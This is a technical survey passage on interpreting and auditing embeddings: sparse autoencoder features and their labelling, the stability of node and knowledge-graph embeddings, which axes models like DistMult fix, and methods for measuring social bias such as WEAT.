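A code computed from an embedding can't contain more information about a concept than the embedding does, and usually contains less. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe two large studies that support this. In one, classifiers using sparse autoencoder features did no better than those using the language model's own vectors on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players. In the other, which tested 500 concepts, four simpler methods did better than the autoencoder. After these results, a Google DeepMind team announced that it would give research on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

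Peng and colleagues reply that both studies began with a concept somebody had already named. Sparse autoencoders are more useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for, such as which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it. The sentence in Tulu 3's training data is a good example. This defence is convincing, but it also means that an auditor who already knows the concept should usually train a classifier on the embedding itself.

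The loss can be very small. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained classifiers to recognise AI-written text. One was a language model fine-tuned for the task, and the others used sparse codes of a language model's internal vectors. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of AI texts a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. "Familiar" texts come from the same source as the training data.

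| Classifier | Familiar texts | New texts | New texts, only well-labelled features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 98.0 | 75.2 | – |
| Sparse code of the fine-tuned model | 97.5 | 76.1 | 75.4 |
| Sparse code of the original model, autoencoder adapted to the task | 92.6 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
| Sparse code of the original model, general autoencoder | 91.4 | 88.9 | 80.9 |

The fair comparison is between the fine-tuned model and its own sparse code, which differ by less than one point. The much better results on new texts come from using the original model, which had not adapted to one set of texts, and not from sparse coding itself.

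#### Labels that are too broad

A feature's label is a guess based on examples. To check each label, Dugan and colleagues gave it to a language model with 50 documents and asked the model to predict how strongly the feature responds to each document. They kept only features whose predicted and actual responses had a correlation of at least 0.7. The last column shows that this filter lowered the score by eight points in one case and not at all in another.

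A label can get a perfect result in this test and still be wrong. Dugan and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears elsewhere in the data, a language model will probably label the feature "Tom", and the label will pass the test. They also informally checked labels by turning them into search patterns and comparing the matches with what the features respond to. About half of the labels were accurate, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

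Automatic labels can also fail to capture what a feature's top words have in common. *Post-ACL notes on the interpretability of sparse word representations* describes a feature whose top words are "coal", "oil", "food", "cotton" and "grain". Its closest match in a database of everyday knowledge is "things found in a house". The best way to catch such errors is to test a label on texts chosen to prove it wrong, such as sentences with "Tom" but no "Hello".

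#### Features that change with the random start

If a second training run produced different features, an auditor's list would partly reflect chance. Clavié and colleagues trained each autoencoder five times and averaged the search scores. Guillot and colleagues trained SPINE ten times and found that its scores varied by only about 0.01. But stable scores don't show that the runs learned the same features, because two runs can score equally well with different features, as two GloVe runs do with different axes.

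The atoms that Arora and colleagues found in word vectors are better evidence, since they largely recurred from one random start to another. But there were only about 2,000 of them, and a list of 65,536 directions leaves much more room to divide the same content differently. An auditor can train several autoencoders and report only the features that appear in all of them. Lists of questions or thesaurus groups avoid the problem, because their names don't depend on training.

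#### Concepts missing from the list

A fixed list, such as a thesaurus or a set of questions, contains only what somebody thought to include, so a text with a low value on every named axis may still contain something the list omits. Autoencoders avoid this limit, but the features they find are known to be incomplete and to depend on the training data, as Park and colleagues note.

The supplier of the labels may also have removed some. Jiang and colleagues had labels for only 61,521 of their 65,536 features, and suggest that this is because Goodfire, which supplied the labels, had removed many harmful ones. An auditor checking for harmful content would need those labels.

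### The size of the trade-off

The next table shows how much of the original score each readable version keeps. A figure above 100% means the readable version does better.

| Readable version | Entries | Similarity | Analogies | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe aligned with a thesaurus | 300 | 105% | 100% | – |
| Sparse codes of GloVe | 3,000 | 97% | 77% | – |
| Anchor texts | 500 | 96% | – | 83% |
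| Autoencoder on passage embeddings, 32 active | 32 times the embedding | – | – | 80% |
| Autoencoder on passage embeddings, 128 active | 32 times the embedding | – | – | 90% |
| Token features, Nomic | 32,768 | – | – | 101% |
| Token features, GTE-ModernColBERT | 32,768 | – | – | 91% |

Making an embedding readable doesn't always reduce its accuracy. When it does, scores on similarity tests fall only a little, but scores on search and analogies can fall by up to a quarter. Shortening an embedding also hurts search most. In both cases, this is probably because search depends on small differences between many similar texts, and an approximate code loses these first.

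The extra length adds little storage or computation, because software can skip the zeros. Park and colleagues needed 0.57 gigabytes to index 8.8 million passages with about 23 entries each. The same number of ordinary 768-dimensional embeddings, at 32 bits per number, would take 27 gigabytes. Codes built from yes-or-no questions do take a lot of computation, because a model has to answer about 10,000 questions for every new text.

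Much of the remaining work is writing and checking labels. The thesaurus groups already existed, and anchor texts need no labels, although readers have to interpret the similarities themselves. A large autoencoder needs tens of thousands of labels and a way to check them. Testing 65,536 features on 50 documents each, as Dugan and colleagues do for their features, would take about 3.3 million judgements. In practice only a language model can make that many, so the accuracy of the list also depends on the model that checks it.

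## Node and knowledge graph embeddings

People can often guess what a dimension of a word embedding measures by looking at the words with the highest values in it. This rarely works for graphs, because many nodes are customers, accounts or proteins, and people can't guess a meaning from a list like "user 48213, user 907, user 15560". Some researchers therefore compare dimensions with labels from outside the graph, such as the topics bloggers write about. Others compare them with communities, which are groups of nodes with many edges to each other and few to the rest of the graph.

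A concept can also be a structural role. The heads of two unrelated companies hold the same position among their colleagues, but a random walk that starts at one almost never reaches the other. DeepWalk learns from such walks, so nothing in its training makes their vectors similar.

### Labels and communities

Gogoglou, Bruss and Hines (2019), in *On the Interpretability and Evaluation of Graph Representation Learning*, adapted the overlap score that Şenel and colleagues had used for word categories. Their score for a group of $k$ nodes is the percentage of the group found among the $k$ nodes with the highest values in a dimension, or among the $k$ with the lowest. One of their graphs was BlogCatalog, a network of 10,312 bloggers in 39 categories. In a 128-dimensional embedding of this network, dimension 0 mostly matched categories 1 and 15, and dimension 120 matched categories 1, 14 and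 3.

The largest groups matched many dimensions. Gogoglou and colleagues attribute this to the variety of patterns within a large group, but size alone would have a similar effect. Even in a random dimension, a group containing 20% of all nodes will have about 20% of its members among the top 20% of nodes, while a group containing 1% will have only about 1% of its members among the top 1%. They don't report scores for random vectors, so it is hard to tell how much of the match is due to chance.

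They also found that capturing labels took more dimensions than capturing communities. With only 10 dimensions, a classifier identified a blogger's community slightly better than with 128 (0.86 against 0.83). But its score for predicting whether two bloggers share a category rose from 0.55 with 10 dimensions to 0.78 with 128. An auditor may therefore learn little about an outside label, such as occupation or ethnicity, from a dimension that matches a community.

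### The edges behind a dimension

Piaggesi, Khosla and colleagues (2023), in *DINE*, explain a dimension by the edges it helps to predict. DeepWalk scores a possible edge between nodes $u$ and $v$ by their inner product, to which dimension $d$ contributes $u_dv_d$. They define the utility of the dimension for that edge as the fall in the average contribution when they leave the dimension out. With $D$ dimensions, this is

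$$\mu_d(u,v)=\frac1D\sum_{q}u_qv_q-\frac1{D-1}\sum_{q\neq d}u_qv_q=\frac{u_dv_d-\frac1D\,u\cdot v}{D-1}$$

The last expression shows that the utility is positive exactly when the dimension contributes more than average. Suppose four dimensions contribute 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 to an edge. The average is 0.2, so only the first dimension has a positive utility for this edge.

A dimension's subgraph consists of all the edges for which the dimension has a positive utility, and it takes the place of a list of top words. A fuller measure, the Shapley value, would average the effect of removing the dimension over every possible set of other dimensions. But the number of sets doubles with each added dimension, so the Shapley value soon takes too long to calculate.

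To score a dimension, Piaggesi and colleagues compare its subgraph with each community. Precision is the share of the subgraph's edges that belong to the community, and recall is the share of the community's edges that are in the subgraph. They combine the two as

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

and keep the highest value over all communities.

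They illustrate this with an artificial graph of 80 nodes in 8 cliques, groups in which every node has an edge to every other. If the cliques are equal in size, a dimension whose subgraph is exactly one clique scores 1. A dimension that covers two whole cliques has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.67. One that covers half the edges in every clique scores 0.2.

In an 8-dimensional DeepWalk embedding of this graph, most dimensions matched no single clique. DeepWalk uses skip-gram, whose objective leaves the axes arbitrary, and that would be enough to explain the result. Having too few dimensions is an unlikely reason, because eight dimensions are enough for each of the eight cliques to have its own.

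### Retrofitting an embedding with DINE

DINE takes a finished embedding and passes each vector $v$ through a small autoencoder:

$$h(v)=\sigma(W_0v+b_0),\qquad \tilde v=W_1h(v)+b_1$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps every entry of $h(v)$ between 0 and 1, and $h(v)$ becomes the new embedding. Training keeps $\tilde v$ close to $v$, so that little information is lost, and adds two penalties. When the number of new dimensions $K$ is large, the utility of dimension $d$ for an edge is approximately $h_d(u)h_d(v)/K$, so the penalties can shape the subgraphs directly.

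Each dimension can be treated as a list of its values over all nodes, and one penalty pushes these lists towards right angles to each other. Since no value can be negative, two lists are at right angles only if no node has a positive value in both. The penalty therefore pushes each node towards a single dimension, much as a clustering algorithm would. On its own, it might let one dimension account for all the edges, so another penalty favours dimensions of equal total strength. Equal strength suits a network of eight identical cliques better than most real networks, where communities differ in size and people belong to several.

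Real networks don't come with a list of communities, so Piaggesi and colleagues found them with the Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups with more internal edges than chance would produce. The table shows the average match with a community and the accuracy of link prediction. Accuracy here is the probability that a real edge held back from training scores higher than a random pair of unconnected nodes.

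| Network | Match, DeepWalk | Match, with DINE | Links, DeepWalk | Links, with DINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.945 | 0.947 |
| PubMed | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.964 | 0.933 |
| Blog | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.756 | 0.747 |
| Flickr | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.656 | 0.759 |
| Wiki | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.848 | 0.905 |

DINE improved the match on every network, and link prediction scores fell by at most 0.03. The subgraphs also became smaller. On Citeseer, a network of scientific papers with 3,668 edges, the sparsity scores imply that a typical subgraph had about 590 edges before DINE and about 180 after it.

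The match scores are still modest. All the averages in the table are below 0.67, the score a dimension would get if it merged two equal communities. These averages also cover only the best-matching dimensions that together account for 90% of the edges. Part of the gain is expected, because DINE's training rewards subgraphs that don't overlap and Louvain communities don't overlap either.

DINE does not always help. On Flickr, it lowered the match from 0.63 to 0.60 for vectors from a graph neural network. SPINE, the sparse autoencoder for word vectors, matched communities better than DINE on three of the five networks but predicted links less well on all of them. *Disentangled and Self-Explainable Node Representation Learning* (Piaggesi, Panisson and Khosla, 2024) proposes another method, which aims to align each dimension with a distinct structure in the graph.

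### A dimension that follows education

A good match shows which edges a dimension represents, but someone still has to find out what those edges have in common. Lüken, Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues (2025) did this for the whole population of the Netherlands in *Population-Scale Network Embeddings Expose Educational Divides in Network Structure*. Their network, built from official registers, has 17.4 million residents and 1.4 billion ties between neighbours, colleagues, relatives, classmates and household members.

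They used the embeddings to predict which members of a survey panel had voted for a right-wing populist party in the 2023 election. With the original embedding, all dimensions contributed about equally to the prediction. After DINE, dimension 17 contributed noticeably more than the others. In a model that also included personal characteristics, it was the second most important predictor, after trust in the government. DINE did not change the accuracy of the predictions.

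Lüken and colleagues then calculated the utility of dimension 17 for every tie in the country. It was mostly positive for ties between university classmates and tended to be negative for ties between classmates in vocational education. For most other types of tie, it was centred on zero. When they added up the utilities of each person's ties, the totals showed a similar contrast between people with university and vocational degrees. These totals barely correlated with age (−0.05) or income (0.08), so education is a reasonable label for the dimension.

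An auditor would hope to do this with an embedding, but DINE alone was not enough. The researchers could name the dimension only because they also had official records of everyone's education. The embeddings added little to the information in those records. Embeddings alone predicted votes less well than personal characteristics did, scoring 0.09 lower on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Adding the best embeddings to the personal characteristics raised the score by only 0.011.

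They repeated the analysis with the embedding from the second-best model. One dimension again stood out and followed education, but it was only the third most important predictor, and its correlation with income was 0.17. The finding about education seems robust, but the details depend on the embedding.

### Concepts from a knowledge base

If nodes have names, an auditor can look for a concept's subspace, as with word embeddings. Idahl, Khosla and Anand (2019), in *Finding Interpretable Concept Spaces in Node Embeddings using Knowledge Bases*, embedded Wikipedia pages using the hyperlinks between them. They took their concepts from YAGO, a knowledge base that sorts Wikipedia's entries into a hierarchy, with theoretical physicists under physicists and physicists under scientists.

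For each concept, they learn a matrix $B$ that brings its members together. Training repeatedly picks two members $a$ and $p$ and a non-member $n$, and reduces

$$\max\{\|B(a-p)\|-\|B(a-n)\|+m,\;0\}$$

The loss is zero once the non-member is at least a margin $m$ further from $a$ than the other member is. The margin grows with distance in the hierarchy. For the concept of theoretical physicists, it is 1 when the non-member is another kind of physicist and 2 when the non-member is a scientist in another field. To test whether a concept applies to a new page, the method applies $B$ and measures the page's distance from the average of the members.

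The error on held-out pages was lower for narrow concepts, such as theoretical physicists, than for broad ones, such as people. Idahl and colleagues suggest that broad concepts may need a nonlinear subspace. They ranked concepts for only two pages, Albert Einstein and Donald Trump. For Einstein, distances in the original embedding already ranked the right concepts first, but by small margins. The learned matrices widened those margins in the DeepWalk embedding. For Trump, one ranking put "leaders of organizations" first, which fits him even though YAGO does not list him there. An apparent error in an embedding can therefore be a gap in the knowledge base, which an auditor would have to check by hand.

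Auditors can also interpret the distances between nodes instead of the axes. Shakespeare and Roth (2024), in *Interpreting Node Embedding Distances Through n-order Proximity Neighbourhoods*, embedded two networks of musicians who appear in the same playlists or listening sessions on the streaming service Deezer. They expanded a circle around each artist in the embedding and recorded how soon it included the artist's neighbours in the network. SVD, an older method, kept neighbours closer than DeepWalk, node2vec or a deep autoencoder did. An auditor who needs to explain why two nodes are close may therefore do better with SVD.

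### How much node embeddings change between runs

Explanations of either kind are of limited use if retraining gives a different embedding. In *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings*, Schumacher, Reichelt and Strohmaier (2026) trained more than 150,000 embeddings with five methods and between 4 and 4,096 dimensions. On seven real networks, they ran each combination of method and number of dimensions 30 times.

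Accuracy barely changed from run to run, but the embeddings and individual predictions often did. Embeddings from node2vec generally became more stable as the number of dimensions increased. With GraphSAGE, a graph neural network, agreement between lists of nearest neighbours peaked at a moderate number of dimensions and then declined. The most stable size was often not the most accurate, so choosing a size by accuracy alone doesn't ensure stable results.

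One of their measures rotates one embedding onto another as closely as possible and averages the cosines between the two vectors of each node. By this measure, node2vec was often almost perfectly stable at large embedding sizes. But a rotation in many dimensions can make even unrelated embeddings look alike. For random vectors of $d$ dimensions, the best rotation gives an average cosine of about $0.85\sqrt{d/N}$ when the number of nodes $N$ is much larger than $d$. For their Wikipedia network of 2,405 nodes, random vectors would score about 0.2 at 128 dimensions and above 0.8 at 4,096. This may partly explain why Schumacher and colleagues found that larger artificial graphs needed more dimensions before their scores became high.

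All their measures of the embeddings themselves ignore rotation. A perfect score would mean that the geometry is the same in every run, but dimension 17 could still differ each time.

### Which axes a knowledge graph model fixes

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a head, a relation and a tail, such as (France, has capital, Paris). A model learns a vector for each entity and a vector or matrix for each relation, and uses them to score how plausible a triple is. To fill a gap such as (France, has capital, ?), it ranks all entities by their scores. Three well-known models score a triple with head $h$ and tail $t$ as follows:

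$$\text{TransE: } -\|h+r-t\|\qquad \text{RESCAL: } h^\top R\,t\qquad \text{DistMult: } \sum_i r_i\,h_i\,t_i$$

In TransE, the relation $r$ is a vector that should lead from the head entity to the tail entity. RESCAL gives each relation a full matrix $R$, while DistMult allows only a diagonal one. *A Non-commutative Bilinear Model for Answering Path Queries in Knowledge Graphs* (2019) points out that the diagonal matrix needs far fewer parameters but gives the same score when the head and tail are swapped. DistMult therefore gives "A is the parent of B" the same score as "B is the parent of A". According to *Updating Embeddings for Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2021), each entry of a DistMult relation describes whether the corresponding entries of the two entities should match.

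Carrington and colleagues showed that any invertible change of axes leaves the fit of word2vec and GloVe unchanged. The changes that preserve the fit are different for each of these three models.

In TransE, we can rotate all vectors with an orthogonal matrix $Q$ and shift all entities by the same vector $c$:

$$\|(Qh+c)+Qr-(Qt+c)\|=\|Q(h+r-t)\|=\|h+r-t\|$$

Rotating the space preserves ordinary Euclidean distances, but stretching it in one direction changes some of them. Some versions of TransE instead measure distance as the sum of the absolute differences. A general rotation changes that distance too, so the only remaining freedom is to reorder the axes and flip their signs.

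RESCAL allows any invertible matrix $A$. If we replace each entity $e$ with $Ae$ and each relation $R$ with $(A^{-1})^\top R A^{-1}$, the changes cancel:

$$(Ah)^\top (A^{-1})^\top R\,A^{-1}(At)=h^\top R\,t$$

Adding a penalty on large entries generally narrows this freedom to rotations, as it does for word embeddings.

DistMult allows much less freedom to change the coordinates, because its relation matrices must stay diagonal. With the toy vectors for king, (1, 1), and queen, (1, −1), and a relation with weights (2, 1), the score is 2 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 × (−1) = 1. After a turn of 45 degrees, king is (0, 1.41) and queen is (1.41, 0). Each coordinate is now zero for one of them, so the score is 0 for any relation weights and cannot match the original 1.

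For a general proof, let $D_r$ and $D_s$ be the diagonal matrices of two relations with no zero weights, and let $B=A^{-1}$. After the change of axes, both $B^\top D_rB$ and $B^\top D_sB$ must be diagonal. Multiplying the inverse of the former by the latter gives

$$B^{-1}\left(D_r^{-1}D_s\right)B$$

which must be diagonal as well. The columns of $B$ are therefore eigenvectors of $D_r^{-1}D_s$, a diagonal matrix with entries $s_i/r_i$. If these ratios all differ, its only eigenvectors lie along the original axes. So $A$ can only reorder the axes and multiply each by a factor, which may be negative. The exception is a pair of axes whose weights are proportional in every relation, and with many relations this is very unlikely.

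ComplEx, a relative of DistMult, uses complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Its score multiplies the head's entry by the relation's entry and the conjugate of the tail's entry, so rotating a given entry by the same angle for all entities leaves the score unchanged. The score therefore fixes each axis but not how an entry is divided into real and imaginary parts.

| Model | Changes that leave every score the same | Free parameters with 200 dimensions |
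|---|---|---|
| TransE, Euclidean | Rotating everything and shifting all entities | 20,100 |
| RESCAL | Any invertible change of axes | 40,000 |
| DistMult | Reordering and rescaling axes | 200 |
| ComplEx | Reordering, rescaling and turning each axis | 400 |

### Fixed axes without names

In DistMult, unlike in word2vec, the scores determine the axes, meaning that no other set of axes would give the same scores. But an axis need not correspond to something people have a word for. All relations share the same axes, so a single axis may help to predict capitals, film genres and blood relations. If there are more concepts than dimensions, some axes have to be used for several of them.

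Two training runs may not find the same axes, because training can end in solutions with different scores. Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026), in *Link Prediction or Perdition*, trained seven knowledge graph models five times each. On FB15k-237, a collection of about 14,500 entities from the knowledge base Freebase, DistMult's accuracy hardly varied between runs, but two runs shared on average only 5.6 of an entity's ten nearest neighbours. Rescaling the axes could change the neighbours without changing any score, but most models' predictions were also unstable. For RotatE, which represents relations as rotations, two runs shared on average only 4.3 of their top ten answers.

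TransE was more stable, with runs sharing nearly eight of their top ten answers, even though its axes can be changed in many more ways without affecting its scores. Fixed axes and reproducible answers are therefore separate properties. Méroué and colleagues also found that switching to a different type of graphics processor, with the same random seeds, altered the results about as much as changing the seeds did.

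Few dimensions of a knowledge graph embedding are readable unless the embedding is specially trained, judging by an intrusion test in *Inducing Interpretability in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Chandrahas, Sengupta and colleagues, 2017). For each of 25 dimensions, three people saw the five highest-scoring entities mixed with the lowest-scoring one, and tried to pick out the lowest. The majority succeeded on 12% of the dimensions, slightly less than the 17% expected from guessing. The top five entities of one dimension were "Jurist", "Pipe organ", "USA", "Lions Gate Entertainment" and "UK".

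They then added a term to the training objective that pushes the inner product of two entities towards their pointwise mutual information (PMI) in a large body of text. People now found 84% of the intruders, and the top five entities on one dimension were all university degrees. The standard score for link prediction fell slightly, from 31.6 to 30.4.

It is surprising that this works, because the model scores a triple by inner products between entity and relation vectors, and the new term also depends only on inner products. Rotating the whole embedding therefore doesn't change the objective, so the term can't line up the axes with concepts. More likely, it changes the geometry so that the entities farthest along almost any direction resemble each other. If so, a random rotation of the finished embedding would be just as readable, but Chandrahas and colleagues don't report checking this.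 Their model also isn't DistMult, so the test doesn't show whether DistMult's fixed axes are easier to read.

*Improving Knowledge Graph Embedding Using Simple Constraints* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2018) made ComplEx more readable by keeping the real and imaginary parts of every entity's vector between 0 and 1. As with the non-negative word vectors of Murphy and colleagues, the aim is to record only the features an entity has. The constraint also limits how far one can rotate each axis, because a large rotation would make some parts negative.

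With no negative values, raising the real part of any entry in a relation's vector never lowers a triple's score. Ding and colleagues use this to build in rules such as "a person born in a country probably has its nationality". They push each real part of "born in" to be no larger than the matching real part of "nationality", and the imaginary parts to be equal. Comparing entry by entry makes sense only if the axes are fixed. The researchers report better link prediction and a more clearly structured embedding.

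### Social bias in knowledge graph embeddings

An auditor can measure bias in a knowledge graph embedding without readable axes. Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings*, asked whether making a person "more male" in the model raises the score for a given profession. They began by comparing the scores of Barack and Michelle Obama, but the results were mostly noise. "Military commander" was ranked as a female profession, although Wikidata listed 1,077 men and no women in it. Comparing Donald and Melania Trump instead produced almost entirely different lists of professions.

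Their final method moves one person's vector a small step in the direction that most increases the score for "male" relative to "female", then compares each profession's score before and after. They average each profession's change in score over all people in the graph.

For their version of TransE, the result is simpler than the procedure suggests. This version scores a triple by the inner product $(h+r)\cdot t$ instead of a distance. If $m$ and $f$ are the vectors for "male" and "female", the step changes a person's vector $e$ to $e+\alpha(m-f)$, where $\alpha$ is the size of the step. The score for a profession $p$ then changes by

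$$(e+\alpha(m-f)+r)\cdot p-(e+r)\cdot p=\alpha\,(m-f)\cdot p$$

The person and the relation both drop out, leaving only the inner product of the profession's vector with a gender direction. The effect is therefore the same for everyone, and no averaging is needed. Bolukbasi and colleagues made the same kind of measurement on word embeddings. Fisher and colleagues argue that measures designed for word embeddings don't suit knowledge graphs because they ignore the relations. Their argument is stronger for ComplEx, where the effect is also the same for everyone but depends on the vectors for the gender and profession relations.

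They trained 200-dimensional TransE vectors on Wikidata. These are some of the professions with the strongest associations:

| Profession | Association | Score | Men in Wikidata | Women in Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banker | male | 0.121 | 6,664 | 280 |
| Engineer | male | 0.103 | 27,333 | 1,124 |
| Priest | male | 0.089 | 21,781 | 270 |
| Homekeeper | female | 0.120 | 1 | 322 |
| Nurse | female | 0.108 | 212 | 1,896 |

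The associations mostly follow the counts. One exception is that priests are more heavily male than bankers but have a lower score. ComplEx vectors trained on part of Freebase gave similar results, with nurses and fashion models on the female side.

The method also works for other attributes, such as ethnicity, religion and nationality. In one comparison, the embedding associated publishers with Jewish rather than African American people, although Wikidata had 16 Jewish and 18 African American publishers. Fisher and colleagues present this as a bias that a simple count would miss, but comparing rates instead of counts would have revealed the association without any embedding. Wikidata recorded the ethnicity of 16,280 people as African American and only 1,588 as Jewish, so publishers were about nine times as common in the Jewish group.

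The scores depend on the step size and have no natural unit, so they can rank professions but can't show how much harm the bias does. Fisher and colleagues give the example that a system that checks new facts before adding them to the graph might be less likely to accept that a woman is a politician. To find out, an auditor would have to run such a system on true facts about women and men and compare how many it rejects for each group.

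## Finding out what an embedding encodes

Audits often report that an embedding "encodes" gender or race, but "encodes" can mean four different things. Suppose a company deletes applicants' names from their job applications and then turns the applications into embeddings.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Gender is recoverable | A model of any kind predicts gender from new embeddings better than a suitable baseline |
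| Gender is linearly recoverable | A weighted sum of the dimensions predicts gender |
| Gender is associated with an occupation | Words for that occupation lie closer to male words than to female ones, compared with words for other occupations |
| A hiring program uses gender | The program's output changes when the applicant's gender changes and nothing else does |

A linearly recoverable concept is also recoverable, but otherwise none of these claims implies another. For example, suppose men have embeddings at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and women at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Multiplying the two coordinates recovers gender, giving 1 for every man and −1 for every woman, but a weighted sum of the coordinates with a cut-off classifies at most three of the four points correctly.

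An embedding can separate "he" from "she" perfectly while placing "engineer" at the same distance from both. Gender can then be recovered from the embedding even though it isn't associated with engineering. In the toy embedding of king, queen, man and woman, a program that uses only the royalty information gives king and queen the same score, although gender is just as easy to read.

An auditor can show that a hiring program uses gender by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in details that reveal the applicant's gender. Comparing the program's error rates for men and women measures a harm more directly, but a gap can have causes other than the use of gender, such as fewer training examples for one group.

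### Why single dimensions give false reassurance

Because the dimensions have no names, an auditor might correlate each one with gender and report that no correlation is large. That report can be badly misleading. Suppose men average 0.1 and women −0.1 in each of 300 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The correlation between gender and any one dimension is only 0.1, and a cut-off on that dimension classifies the gender of 54% of people correctly.

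Now add up all 300 dimensions. Men average 30 and women −30. If the dimensions are independent within each group, the standard deviation of the sum is only √300, or about 17, because random variation partly cancels out. A cut-off at zero now gets 96% of people right. (If the dimensions all rose and fell together, adding them up would gain nothing.)

In a sample of 200 people, chance alone produces correlations of about 0.07, so most of these dimensions would hardly stand out. But a classifier weighted by the average difference between the men and women in that sample would classify about 92% of new people correctly. Deleting suspicious dimensions doesn't help much, because after any 30 are removed, the sum of the rest still classifies 95% correctly.

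### Chest X-rays with no visible pattern

A plot of the embeddings can be just as reassuring. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) examined six models that embed X-ray images and medical reports in the same space. They used PCA to reduce the embeddings to two dimensions, coloured the points by the patient's sex, race or age, and found no clear pattern.

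They then trained classifiers on the image embeddings, keeping all of each patient's images in the same part of the data. The table shows the AUC of a linear classifier and a small neural network. For two groups, the AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random member of one group higher than a random member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Sex, linear | Sex, network | Race, linear | Race, network | Age, linear | Age, network |
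|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| BioViL | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| BioViL-T | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| CheXzero | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| CXR-CLIP | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The network recovered all three attributes from every model. For MedCLIP, the linear classifier predicted sex little better than chance, while the network predicted it very well. The information about sex in MedCLIP therefore seems hard to extract linearly, although a poorly fitted linear classifier would give the same result.

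A PCA plot shows the two directions in which the embeddings vary most. In the example with 300 dimensions, the direction that separates men from women has a variance of 4 and every other direction has a variance of 1, so the plot would reveal it. But if two other properties varied more, the plot would show those instead. X-rays probably have many such properties, including disease and the patient's position. Sourget and colleagues also compared the average embeddings of different patient groups and found small differences spread over many dimensions, but the gap between images and reports was concentrated in a few dimensions and easy to see.

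They warn that these results don't show that the models use the attributes to diagnose disease. Their own measurements support the warning. The network recovered sex more accurately than age from every model, but diagnostic performance differed more between age groups than between the sexes.

### WEAT, a test for associations

The best-known test for associations is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced it in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), basing it on the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure biases in people. They found a range of known human biases in word vectors trained on web text.

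WEAT takes two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$. For each target word $w$, it computes

$$s(w)=\overline{\cos}(w,A)-\overline{\cos}(w,B)$$

Here $\overline{\cos}(w,A)$ is the average cosine between $w$ and the words in $A$, so $s(w)$ is positive if $w$ is closer on average to $A$ than to $B$. The effect size compares the two sets of targets:

$$d=\frac{\bar s_X-\bar s_Y}{\sigma}$$

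where $\bar s_X$ and $\bar s_Y$ are the average values of $s$ in each set, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $s$ over all the target words.

One of the original tests compares flowers and insects with pleasant and unpleasant words. Here is a small version with invented cosines.

| | love | gift | filth | poison | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| tulip | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
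| wasp | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.20 |
| flea | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.10 |

The flowers average 0.25 and the insects −0.15, a difference of 0.40. The standard deviation of the four values is 0.206, so the effect size is 1.94, close to the maximum of 2.

A permutation test then checks how often a random division of the target words would give a result at least as extreme. There are only six ways to divide four words into a first and a second pair, so even the most extreme result has a one-in-six chance of coming up. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) also notes that a large effect size does not guarantee statistical significance. The full test has 25 flower words and 25 insect words, which can be divided in about 126 trillion ways.

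The effect size also doesn't measure how strong an association is. If every value of $s$ in the table were ten times smaller, the effect size would still be 1.94, because the difference and the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. An auditor should therefore report the difference of 0.40 as well.

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) doesn't depend on readable axes, because rotating an embedding doesn't affect the score. But stretching it along some axes more than others can change the score, so two embeddings that fit the corpus equally well can have different scores.

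### Words, frequencies and harms

A WEAT score applies only to the words on its lists. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) gives the example of a list that compares mathematics and the arts. Its score measures the association between gender and school subjects, and may differ from a score for gender and jobs. A score can also be near zero when the individual associations are strong, if some jobs on a list lean male and others lean female, so that they cancel out. According to *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

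How often a word occurs also affects its score. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) computed $s$ for the words of English Wikipedia, with eight female words as $A$ and eight male words as $B$. Very frequent words tended to come out as male, and with GloVe, rare words came out as female.

To test whether this reflected real differences in how people use the words, Valentini and colleagues shuffled the whole corpus at random. The pattern remained, even though shuffling kept only each word's frequency and removed the contexts that could carry stereotypes. They suspect it arises because male words are more frequent than female ones ("he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million). *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) reports that changing only the frequency of "he" can reverse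 the order of words on the gender scale.

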